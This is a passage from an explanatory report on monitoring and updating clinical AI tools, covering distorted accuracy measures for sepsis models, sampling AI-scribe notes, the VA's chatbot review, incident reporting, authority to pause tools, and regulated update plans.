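*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the measured positive predictive value (PPV) was about 65% below. With a 65% error, a true PPV of 40% would be measured as 14%.

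They propose correcting the figures by adding back the cases that treatment prevented:

true PPV = observed PPV + (cases prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the example, this gives 20% + 20/100, or 40%. The hospital can't see which patients would have deteriorated without the treatment, so it has to estimate the number of cases prevented from how much the treatment lowers the risk and how many more patients now receive it. Here, 100 more patients get a treatment that lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, which prevents 20 cases.

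The correction worked well in the simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can be badly wrong, and a hospital can't prove that it has adjusted for every difference between the two groups. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not yet suit Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient repeatedly.

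The alternatives have problems too. A hospital could hide the alerts for a random group of patients, but those patients might miss a useful warning. It could look only at patients who received no treatment, but Feng (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warns that this can produce false alarms about the model. It could track deaths or other outcomes, but these also change with the season, other treatments and how often staff follow the alerts.

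A simpler check is to count cases among unflagged patients. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment prompted by alerts does not distort this figure, as long as the model influences staff only through its alerts. In the example, 11 of every 1,000 unflagged patients deteriorate. If that rate doubled, the hospital should investigate, although its patients might simply have become sicker.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients trigger a sepsis alert and 10 of them have sepsis, so the PPV is 10%. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for the other 90, eight of whom have organ dysfunction from another cause. A computer applying the Sepsis-3 definition may count all eight as sepsis, which raises the measured PPV to 18%.

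A prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have worked, the prediction will count as correct when the patient dies. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe this danger in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* and argue for judging models by their effects on decisions and patients as well as by their accuracy.

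### How many notes to read each month

AI scribes are easier to monitor because a recording of the consultation stays the same whatever the doctor does next. Each month, reviewers can compare a random sample of the scribe's drafts with the recordings. They should also check the signed notes to see which errors reached the record. If they read only the signed notes, doctors' corrections could hide a decline in the accuracy of the scribe's drafts.

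Suppose 2% of drafts contained a harmful error when the hospital approved the scribe, and the hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles to 4%. It sets an alarm limit, the number of faulty drafts in a month that triggers an investigation. The limits below are the lowest that keep the chance of a false alarm in any month under 5%.

| Drafts read per month | Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 4% | Hours at 5 minutes each |
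|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2% | 21% | 8 |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 55% | 17 |
| 400 | 14 | 3% | 73% | 33 |
| 600 | 19 | 4% | 88% | 50 |

Reading about 400 drafts a month is a reasonable target for a large hospital. This would give it a 93% chance of noticing a doubling in the rate of faulty drafts within two months, with a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Reading 200 takes half the time and gives a 91% chance of noticing within three months. Whether faster detection justifies the extra reading depends on how many notes the scribe writes. At 1,000 notes a day, a doubling adds about 600 faulty drafts a month.

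A clinic that can read only 100 drafts a month would miss a doubling in about four months out of five. It could combine four months of results and use the limit for 400 drafts, or share the work with other clinics that use the same version of the product.

The starting rate also has to be accurate. If a hospital finds eight faulty drafts in 400, its estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true rate was 3% all along, a limit of 14 would set off a false alarm in nearly a third of months. The hospital should combine several months of results before it sets the limit.

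Reviewers need to use the same definition of an error every month, because Fox and colleagues found that stricter or looser instructions could change the measured error rate several-fold. Planting a few known errors in each sample shows whether reviewers have become better or worse at finding them. Otherwise, if tired reviewers miss more errors, the scribe may appear to have improved.

The outcome a model predicts may take weeks to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Hospitals can also track how often clinicians override the tool, although a falling rate could mean either that its advice has improved or that clinicians are being less careful.

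There is no agreed standard for when such figures should lead to action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this among the questions researchers still need to answer. Until they do, a hospital has to choose its own limits, which should be tighter for errors that could kill someone.

### General chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for veterans. It gave staff two general chatbots that they could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA's independent Office of Inspector General first warned of a possible risk to patients in January 2026, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It published its full findings in June 2026, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

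Staff had uploaded 135 prompts (written instructions for the chatbots) to an internal sharing app. The inspectors classed 79 of these as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. The department did not test the prompts or the text they produced.

The department did apply safeguards to an AI scribe it was piloting. Federal policy treats AI as "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's health or safety. The department classed the scribe as high-impact, which meant testing it before use, monitoring it, training staff and collecting their feedback. It did not class the chatbots this way, although most of the clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe.

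Department leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fit a White House budget office memo telling agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but the memo also required safeguards in proportion to the risk. The inspector general rejected the comparison to search engines because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record. That objection seems right. Central approval of every prompt might well have been impractical, but the department could have tested the few prompts that staff used most for clinical notes.

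The chatbots also changed soon after the inspection. Neither could search the web when the inspectors examined them, but the department later reported that Copilot Chat could. Any earlier test of its answers would have needed repeating.

The department's patient-safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the chatbots caused no problems, because the system had no category for AI and the department had no way to identify AI-written records. If a chatbot left a drug out of a note and the patient missed a dose, staff would probably report a medication error and might never learn that AI was involved.

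The inspector general did not measure the chatbots' error rates or describe a case in which one harmed a patient. For evidence of the risk, it relied partly on the error rates that Asgari and colleagues found in notes written by GPT-4. The 135 prompts are only those that staff chose to share, and the department could not say how widely staff used the chatbots for clinical work. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat with tested prompts to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and they checked its output against the originals.

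The inspector general made three recommendations:

- define which clinical uses of the chatbots are acceptable and who oversees them
- consider giving the chatbots the same safeguards as the scribe
- include AI in existing patient-safety programmes and train staff to report AI problems

The department accepted the first in principle and the other two fully, with a target of April 2027 for all three. It plans guidance on testing before use, continued monitoring and penalties for misuse. Its patient-safety centre now has a representative on an AI assessment committee and plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. Adding the category depends partly on the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system. The centre had asked for such a category in 2025 but got no decision.

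A new category will help only if staff know that AI wrote the text, so the department should also label AI-written notes in the record. Investigators could then use the labels to find other notes from the same tool when one turns out to be wrong.

### Clinicians after launch

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is stronger than the evidence supports, because 12 studies are a small sample and a hospital may have had a monitoring committee that the researchers did not mention.

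Projects that monitor a tool after launch can still fail to check its accuracy. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a monitoring plan for AI scribes that covered 8,527 consultations. The plan measured documentation time and burnout but did not check whether the notes were accurate or complete.

Clinicians can notice problems that automatic monitoring misses. A dashboard might show that a sepsis model sends the usual number of alerts, while nurses on one ward know that most of them now arrive after treatment has started. A hospital needs a quick way for staff to report this, a named person who reads the reports, and a reply to each one so that staff see a reason to keep reporting.

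### ECRI's reporting network

Even a hospital that investigates its own errors may have no good way to warn others. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a tool's poor performance for certain patient groups, or its poor fit with a hospital's work, does not belong in the usual reporting systems. The FDA's device reports are no substitute, because they rarely establish causes and many AI tools are not medical devices.

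In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors. The network is free and confidential, and has collected reports of medical device problems since 1972. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they notify the manufacturer and may publish a warning with advice for other hospitals.

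ECRI also surveyed 124 leaders in hospital quality, safety, risk and compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine percent, or about 11 people, knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or influenced a care decision, and 35% were unsure whether one had. The survey did not count outputs, so it can't show how often AI makes mistakes. But the respondents were responsible for safety, so the share who didn't know is worrying.

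The reporting network can't measure error rates either, since nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how often hospitals use each tool. It should be most useful for finding faults that many hospitals share. If three hospitals report that the same version of an AI scribe confuses two drugs, ECRI can warn the rest.

In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said it had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part and had begun receiving reports about AI through its network. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The contract concerns devices, so it may do little for AI scribes and billing software.

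### What to put in an incident report

Hospitals first have to decide what counts as an AI safety event, as AHRQ recommends. The definition should include errors that staff caught in time, because the next person may miss the same one. A useful report contains:

- the tool, its version, and the date and time
- the exact output, with the recording, scan or chart data it came from
- what the output should have been, and how the reporter knows
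- what staff did because of it, and what happened to the patient
- how someone noticed the error
- whether it has happened before or happens again with the same input

A report that reads "the scribe got an allergy wrong" gives an investigator little information. In the case that Fox and colleagues found, a good report would include the recording in which the patient's answer was inaudible, the note that listed an aspirin allergy, and a statement of whether a doctor had withheld aspirin. The investigator could then search for other notes in which the scribe had filled in an inaudible answer.

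This evidence can disappear quickly. A hospital that deletes recordings once the doctor signs the note should automatically keep the recording whenever someone reports an error. Staff should not have to complete the whole report during a shift. They could press a button and write one sentence, while the software saves its version number, the output and the source.

### Who may take a tool offline

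Schabacker urged hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates this into overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. A hospital could divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tool for one patient | The clinician treating the patient | A surgeon doubts the instrument position on the screen |
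| Pause it on a ward or in a clinic | The senior clinician on duty | A scribe writes the wrong drug in two notes in one morning |
| Suspend it across the hospital | A named safety lead, available at any hour | A changed data feed makes a sepsis model's scores unreliable |
| Start it again | The committee that approved it | The fixed version passes a repeat test |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a similar example from radiology, in which a group including senior radiologists and safety staff can restrict or suspend a tool and require an update. Such a group is well suited to looking for patterns in a tool's failures, but it can't meet in the middle of the night, so someone on duty also needs the power to act.

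Pausing a tool should be easier than restarting it, because a faulty tool can harm patients for as long as it stays on, while an unnecessary pause usually just takes up some staff time. The exception is a tool that staff can no longer work without. A hospital can check for this dependence with a night-shift drill that tests whether staff know whom to call and can care for patients safely with the tool switched off.

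## Updating a model with clinicians' corrections

Pausing a faulty tool stops the immediate harm, but somebody has to fix it before staff use it again. Domain experts can do much of that work by choosing the outcome a model should predict, marking its errors, writing test cases, ranking failures by harm, and judging whether a new version is better.

The outcome a model is trained to predict can matter more than any later correction. Retraining would not have helped the insurer's algorithm find the sickest patients as long as it predicted their costs. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes in version 1 of its sepsis model and by the Sepsis-3 criteria in version 2. It made other changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new outcome.

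### From a reported error to a released fix

Suppose a doctor reports that an AI scribe invented an aspirin allergy after a patient's answer was inaudible. The update could go like this:

1. A second clinician checks the incident report against the recording and confirms the error.
2. A clinician writes what the note should contain, which is "allergies: answer inaudible, ask again" and not "no known allergies".
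3. Clinicians look for the same fault in other notes and grade its worst likely harm. An invented aspirin allergy would go ahead of a wrong date.
4. The developer finds the cause and changes one thing, such as the instruction for handling inaudible answers.
5. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same recordings. Clinicians mark the notes without knowing which version wrote them.
6. If the new version passes, a few users try it first, and the reported case becomes a permanent test.

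The recordings should include patients who state an allergy quietly but audibly. Otherwise, a scribe that marked every answer as inaudible would pass.

Using the same recordings also shows which errors are new. In this invented example, clinicians check 400 notes from each version for harmful errors.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 376 | 4 | 380 |
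| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 388 | 12 | 400 |

The update lowered the error rate from 5% to 3%, correcting 12 notes but introducing errors in four others. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Clinicians should also read the four new errors. If the 12 corrections were to minor dosing errors and one of the new errors was a dangerous false allergy entry, the hospital might reasonably reject the update.

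Update cycles can be very short. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* describes a trial of software that answers questions from patients who have had blocked heart arteries opened. Researchers read every log daily, two clinical experts check a random 20% of answers each week, and the errors they find feed into weekly updates. Updating weekly fixes faults quickly but leaves little time to test each fix.

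*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for Parkinson's disease, did not use its automated reviews to update the chatbot while the study ran. A separate AI model screened every conversation, and experts reviewed those that it flagged or that users had rated badly. The study also kept the experts who judged critical events separate from development, which was sensible because people usually want their own fixes to work.

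### Refitting the Epic model to local data

Refitting means retraining a model on a hospital's own patients. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the sepsis model's structure and inputs. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Dutta and colleagues tested it on different patients in 2024 and detected no drift over nearly six months.

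Tufts used the general version, so its results offer a tempting comparison.

| | Local version, Mass General Brigham | General version, Tufts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per hospital stay | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, sepsis within eight hours | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| When sepsis begins | First qualifying culture or antibiotics | Once the patient has a culture order, an antibiotic order and signs of organ dysfunction |
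| Score counted per stay for patients with sepsis | Highest at any time before onset | Highest in the eight hours before onset |

The local version did better on both measures, but the methods differed. Counting the highest score from any time before onset probably helped the result at Mass General Brigham, while dating sepsis from the first culture or antibiotics probably hurt it, because the model had to predict sepsis earlier. The two groups of hospitals also treat different patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect refitting to improve the model at Tufts, but they say the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

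The study by Wong and colleagues can't answer the question either, because all four of its health systems had refitted the model before launch. The model's AUROC varied by up to 0.10 across those systems, far more than the 0.03 difference between Tufts and Mass General Brigham.

A hospital can compare the two versions fairly by running both silently on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis. It should set each version's cut-off to catch the same share of cases, then compare the number of false alerts. This is especially important for a small hospital, because a model refitted to few sepsis cases may learn chance patterns and do worse than the general version.

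### Rounds of correction in CREOLA

Asgari and colleagues built a platform called CREOLA to test changes to their note-writing software. In a typical round, GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 consultations, doctors marked the errors, and the results guided the next change. The doctors received £5 per note, so two reviewers for 25 notes cost about £250, plus a senior clinician's time. The team used the same version of GPT-4 throughout, so a change of model could not explain the results.

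| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Listing the facts before writing the note (experiment 3 to 5) | 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for structured notes (experiment 6 to 11) | 4 to 3, including minor ones | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

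The style rules, which resemble corrections a doctor might make to a trainee's notes, required the model to record whether the patient had drug allergies, include important symptoms the patient denied, and list only physical signs under "examination". Listing the facts first made every kind of error more common, although it sounds just as careful, and the team rejected it. A later template method, in experiment 16, also produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8.

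A change that reduced one type of error could increase another. Compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor ones.

The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but between experiments 3 and 8 it rewrote the template, the style rules and the opening instructions, and dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". The results therefore can't show which change helped. With only 25 notes, the drop from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, but the drop from 61 major omissions to none is unlikely to be chance.

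### Four versions of a care agent

Hippocratic AI, a US company, makes Polaris, a system that talks to patients by phone about matters such as follow-up care and appointments. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all nurses, took part in 306,965 interactions with Polaris. The clinicians flagged safety concerns, the company's nurses reviewed these, and physicians decided the complex cases. The company used clinicians' labels to train and adjust the models that check Polaris's answers.

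The test covered four versions. The first predated Polaris and gave correct advice about 80% of the time. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a 2025 account, gives different figures for version 1.0 than the 2026 paper does.

| Version | Correct advice, 2025 account | Correct advice, 2026 paper | Risk of severe harm, 2025 account | Risk of severe harm, 2026 paper |
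|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The 2026 paper also gives 99.58% for the final version tested, but no version in its table has that figure. It gives 99.90% for the newer Polaris 4.0. An outsider would need the error counts for each version to reconcile these figures.

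The discrepancy matters because severe errors rose with version 2.0 in the 2025 figures but fell in the 2026 figures. In the 2025 figures, wrong advice became much rarer overall, but advice that risked severe harm rose from 6 to 10 per 10,000 interactions. In the 2026 figures, severe errors fell by about two-thirds. A developer who tracked only the share of correct advice could miss an increase in severe errors, so clinicians need to grade errors by harm in every version.

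Hippocratic AI developed and ran the test itself, according to *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* (Bhimani, 2025), a post by Hippocratic AI's chief medical officer. Review began with the concerns clinicians flagged, so errors they missed probably counted as correct advice. The company also changed much else between versions, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from clinicians' corrections.

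The test's size is a strength, since rounds of 25 notes would miss most rare errors. The confidence interval around 99.58% implies roughly 64,000 interactions with the final version. If reviewers missed no severe errors, finding none in that many interactions suggests a rate below about 1 in 21,000. A rate near that limit would still allow more than 400 severe errors over the 10 million patient calls the company reports.

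### Rerunning past failures

Developers can best guard against a correction that causes another error by rerunning the same set of past failures on every version of the model. Hippocratic AI has a test of about 300 pairs of easily confused drug names, chosen from problems in live use, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) explores ways to reproduce such mistakes automatically, which could make a test set quicker to build, though clinicians should still check every case.

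Each case needs several runs. If an error occurs in 20% of runs, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it only 11% of the time. The hospital should block a release if any failure that could seriously harm a patient comes back.

A developer can tune a tool until it passes the cases they have already seen without improving it on others. The hospital therefore needs some test cases that the developer never sees, plus a new random sample of ordinary notes or patients for each major update.

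### Corrections that teach the wrong lesson

A model updated with clinicians' decisions can repeat their mistakes. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and clinicians recognise and treat 90 in the first group but only 70 in the second. If the hospital counts only treated patients as cases, it will refit the model on data that label 30 patients with sepsis in the second group as not having it. A test with the same labels would count the model as correct when it missed them. To find such cases, clinicians should review charts without seeing the model's score. The charts should include a random sample of untreated patients and everyone who died or moved to intensive care unexpectedly.

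Clinicians' edits can also mislead a developer, because an edit may correct an error, adjust the style, or add something the clinician learned after the consultation. Nurses interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* changed AI-written text to suit the patient's clinical situation and added missing information. Software could prompt clinicians to give the reason for an edit with one tap, and a reviewer could check edits marked as error corrections against the source before the developer uses them. A sample of unedited text also needs checking, because clinicians miss many errors.

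Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of the AI Consult tool, a second expert rated a random 10% of cases without seeing the first expert's scores. This measures disagreement without requiring two ratings for every case. The trial with weekly updates sets a standard of at least 0.80 for kappa. That may be hard to reach, since the physicians who rated Penda's visits fell far short of it.

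A senior clinician can settle individual disputes. If the same dispute keeps coming up, the experts should rewrite the marking rule and re-mark earlier cases with it. If two answers are both medically reasonable, the test should accept either.

### When the supplier changes the language model

Many healthcare tools run on another company's language model. The software for heart patients, for example, uses ByteDance's commercial Doubao model. If the supplier replaces its model, instructions that corrected the old model's mistakes may stop working or cause new mistakes.

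The contract should therefore provide for notice of changes and a return to an earlier version for the supplier's model as well as the vendor's own software. If the supplier won't agree, the hospital can automatically retest the tool every day on cases it previously got wrong, and pause it if the results suddenly change.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

AI devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they do not keep learning from new patients, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on regulating medical AI. The FDA lets makers agree on future updates with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A maker can then release the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still need a new application.

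*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan:

- a description of the changes the maker may make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The plan can also specify what prompts retraining. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* gives examples such as a set amount of new data, signs of drift, worse performance or a fixed schedule.

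The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used such a plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in different groups of patients.

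The comparison with the previous version matters because an update can meet the device's original target and still miss more patients than the version it replaces. This would happen if the target was 70% sensitivity, the current version achieves 85%, and the update achieves 75%. Even a good plan relies on the maker's test data, so it does not replace a hospital's own test.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. For AI scribes and other tools outside device regulation, a hospital can ask the vendor to include the same three parts in the contract.

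### What to retest after an update

| What changed | What the hospital should retest |
|---|---|
| Instructions or note template | Past failures, and hallucinations and omissions in a random sample of notes |
| Underlying language model | The same, plus how many planted errors reviewers catch and how long review takes |
| Prediction model refitted to new data | Sensitivity, PPV, cut-off and alerts per shift in silent mode, with results for different groups |
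| Laboratory system or other data source | Missing or implausible inputs, and any sudden shift in scores |
| Intended use or type of patient | Full local validation, and whether any regulatory clearance covers the new use |

A hospital should not assume that an old cut-off still works after a model is refitted. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and refitting can change how many patients reach that score. If a vendor can't explain what an update changed, the hospital should test the updated model as thoroughly as a new tool.
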